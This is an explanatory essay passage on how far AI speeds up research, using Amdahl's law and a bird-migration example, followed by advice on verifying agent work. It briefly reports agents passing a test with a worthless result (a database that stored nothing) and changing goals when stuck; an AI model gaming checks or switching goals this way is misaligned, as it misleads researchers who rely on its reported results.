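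Theoretical physicists don't need laboratories, but people still have to read their papers. 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) reports that submissions in high-energy theory rose by about 30% over the previous year, after 20 years in which annual growth never exceeded 8%.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point in 1967 about machines that split a job between several processors. Speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the remaining parts allow:

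```
overall speed-up = 1 / ( (1 − p) + p / s )
```

Here p is the share of the original time that one can speed up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a study of migrating birds takes 50 weeks. Reading, programming, analysis and writing take 30 of them, or 60%, and catching and testing birds takes the other 20. If AI makes the first part 100 times faster, it shrinks from 30 weeks to about a day and a half. The whole study then takes 20.3 weeks, so it is about 2.5 times faster:

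```
1 / (0.4 + 0.6/100) = 1 / 0.406 ≈ 2.46
```

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |

The first large speedup in desk work brings most of the possible gain. Abhijit Chakraborty, a physicist at Virginia Tech, told APS News (2026) that AI can reduce four or five hours of coding to a chat of 10 or 15 minutes, which is 16 to 30 times faster. If AI made all the desk work in the bird study only 16 times faster, the whole study would be 2.3 times faster. Even if the desk work took no time at all, the study would be only 2.5 times faster.

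Faster experiments become much more valuable instead. Halving the fieldwork would have shortened the bird study by 20% before AI, but would shorten it by 49% afterwards. Automation can't easily speed up experiments, though. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

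Amdahl's law treats the slow part as fixed, which may be too pessimistic. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where experiments are the slow part, AI can compare earlier results with many rival theories and propose a more informative next experiment. If a better design needed half as many birds, AI would have shortened the fieldwork. The estimate can also be too optimistic, because the example leaves out time for checking the AI's work. Three weeks of checking would reduce the speed-up from 2.5 to about 2.1.

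### Working with the gap

Researchers with a vague question can follow Strominger's example and look for a part of it that somebody can check. "How do birds navigate at night?" is too open-ended for an agent. A biologist could instead ask it to calculate how many birds a study needs to detect a 20-degree change of heading, or to write the analysis and run it on simulated birds whose behaviour is already known. There is strong evidence that models do well on such parts, including Astra's 49 out of 50. It is only an inference that dividing a project this way leads to better science, because none of these studies compared projects that were divided with projects that weren't. Someone also has to make sure that the parts together still answer the original question.

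Scientists should agree on the test before they see any results, and write down the measurement, the threshold for success and what would count as failure. An agent can try 100 analyses in an afternoon, and if each has a 5% chance of producing a false success, about five will look like discoveries. It also helps to ask what worthless result could pass the test, since an agent may find it, as one did with the database that stored nothing. The dispute over A-Lab is a reason to do the same for laboratory work. Any estimate of how much this precaution improves work with AI agents would be a guess.

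A person should choose the problem and decide whether to abandon a line of work. In the shadow evaluations, agents dropped ideas after one small test and changed the goal when they got stuck, and Chandra and colleagues had a similar impression of agents in physics. A team could require an agent to stop and report when its main hypothesis fails, instead of letting it choose a new goal. This rule is inferred from those failures, and nobody seems to have tested it. The advice may also become outdated quickly, because it rests on current models and most of the measurements come from machine learning. Models can still suggest research directions, as ChatGPT often does for its academic users.

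People will need to keep learning this kind of judgment. Chandra and colleagues note that some of their problems would once have made good first projects for new researchers, but no longer do if the aim is an original result. Georgescu (2026) argues in *The Invariants of Physics Research* that craft and the search for good questions depend on experience, community and time. A supervisor could therefore have students do some calculations without AI, even when a model would finish them sooner.

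Researchers need to schedule time for checking. A model produced the gluon proof in about 12 hours, and the physicists then spent a week checking it and writing the paper. Among the surveyed scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters. Researchers should also check the human work, since several of the apparent model errors in TheoPhysEval turned out to be the experts' mistakes.

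Good records make checking easier. Of the 24 automated research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs that others need to reproduce a run. A team that uses an agent should save the seeds and logs, along with the failed attempts, so that readers can tell whether a result is the best of three attempts or 300.

Finally, researchers can ask a model for many different attempts, especially when testing them is cheap. The 35 successful proteins came from 322 designs. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) shows why the attempts should differ. In its experiment, models had to find the law behind a simulated system with three variables. A model that tends to propose simple laws and tests only where they disagree may never take measurements in the region that would prove them all wrong. When Claude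 Sonnet 5.5 took measurements at three or more values of the neglected variable, it found the true law in all ten trials. The paper therefore recommends spreading early experiments widely and then concentrating on anything unexpected.

A biologist could follow this advice by testing a few birds at several field strengths before testing many at one. Getting varied hypotheses from a model may take more effort, because four leading models once listed the same follow-up experiment first. Using different models, or giving each a different set of papers to read, might help, though this is again an inference. The right number of attempts depends on how much time and money each test takes, so a biologist who gets one migration season a year may have to settle for two or three carefully chosen ideas.
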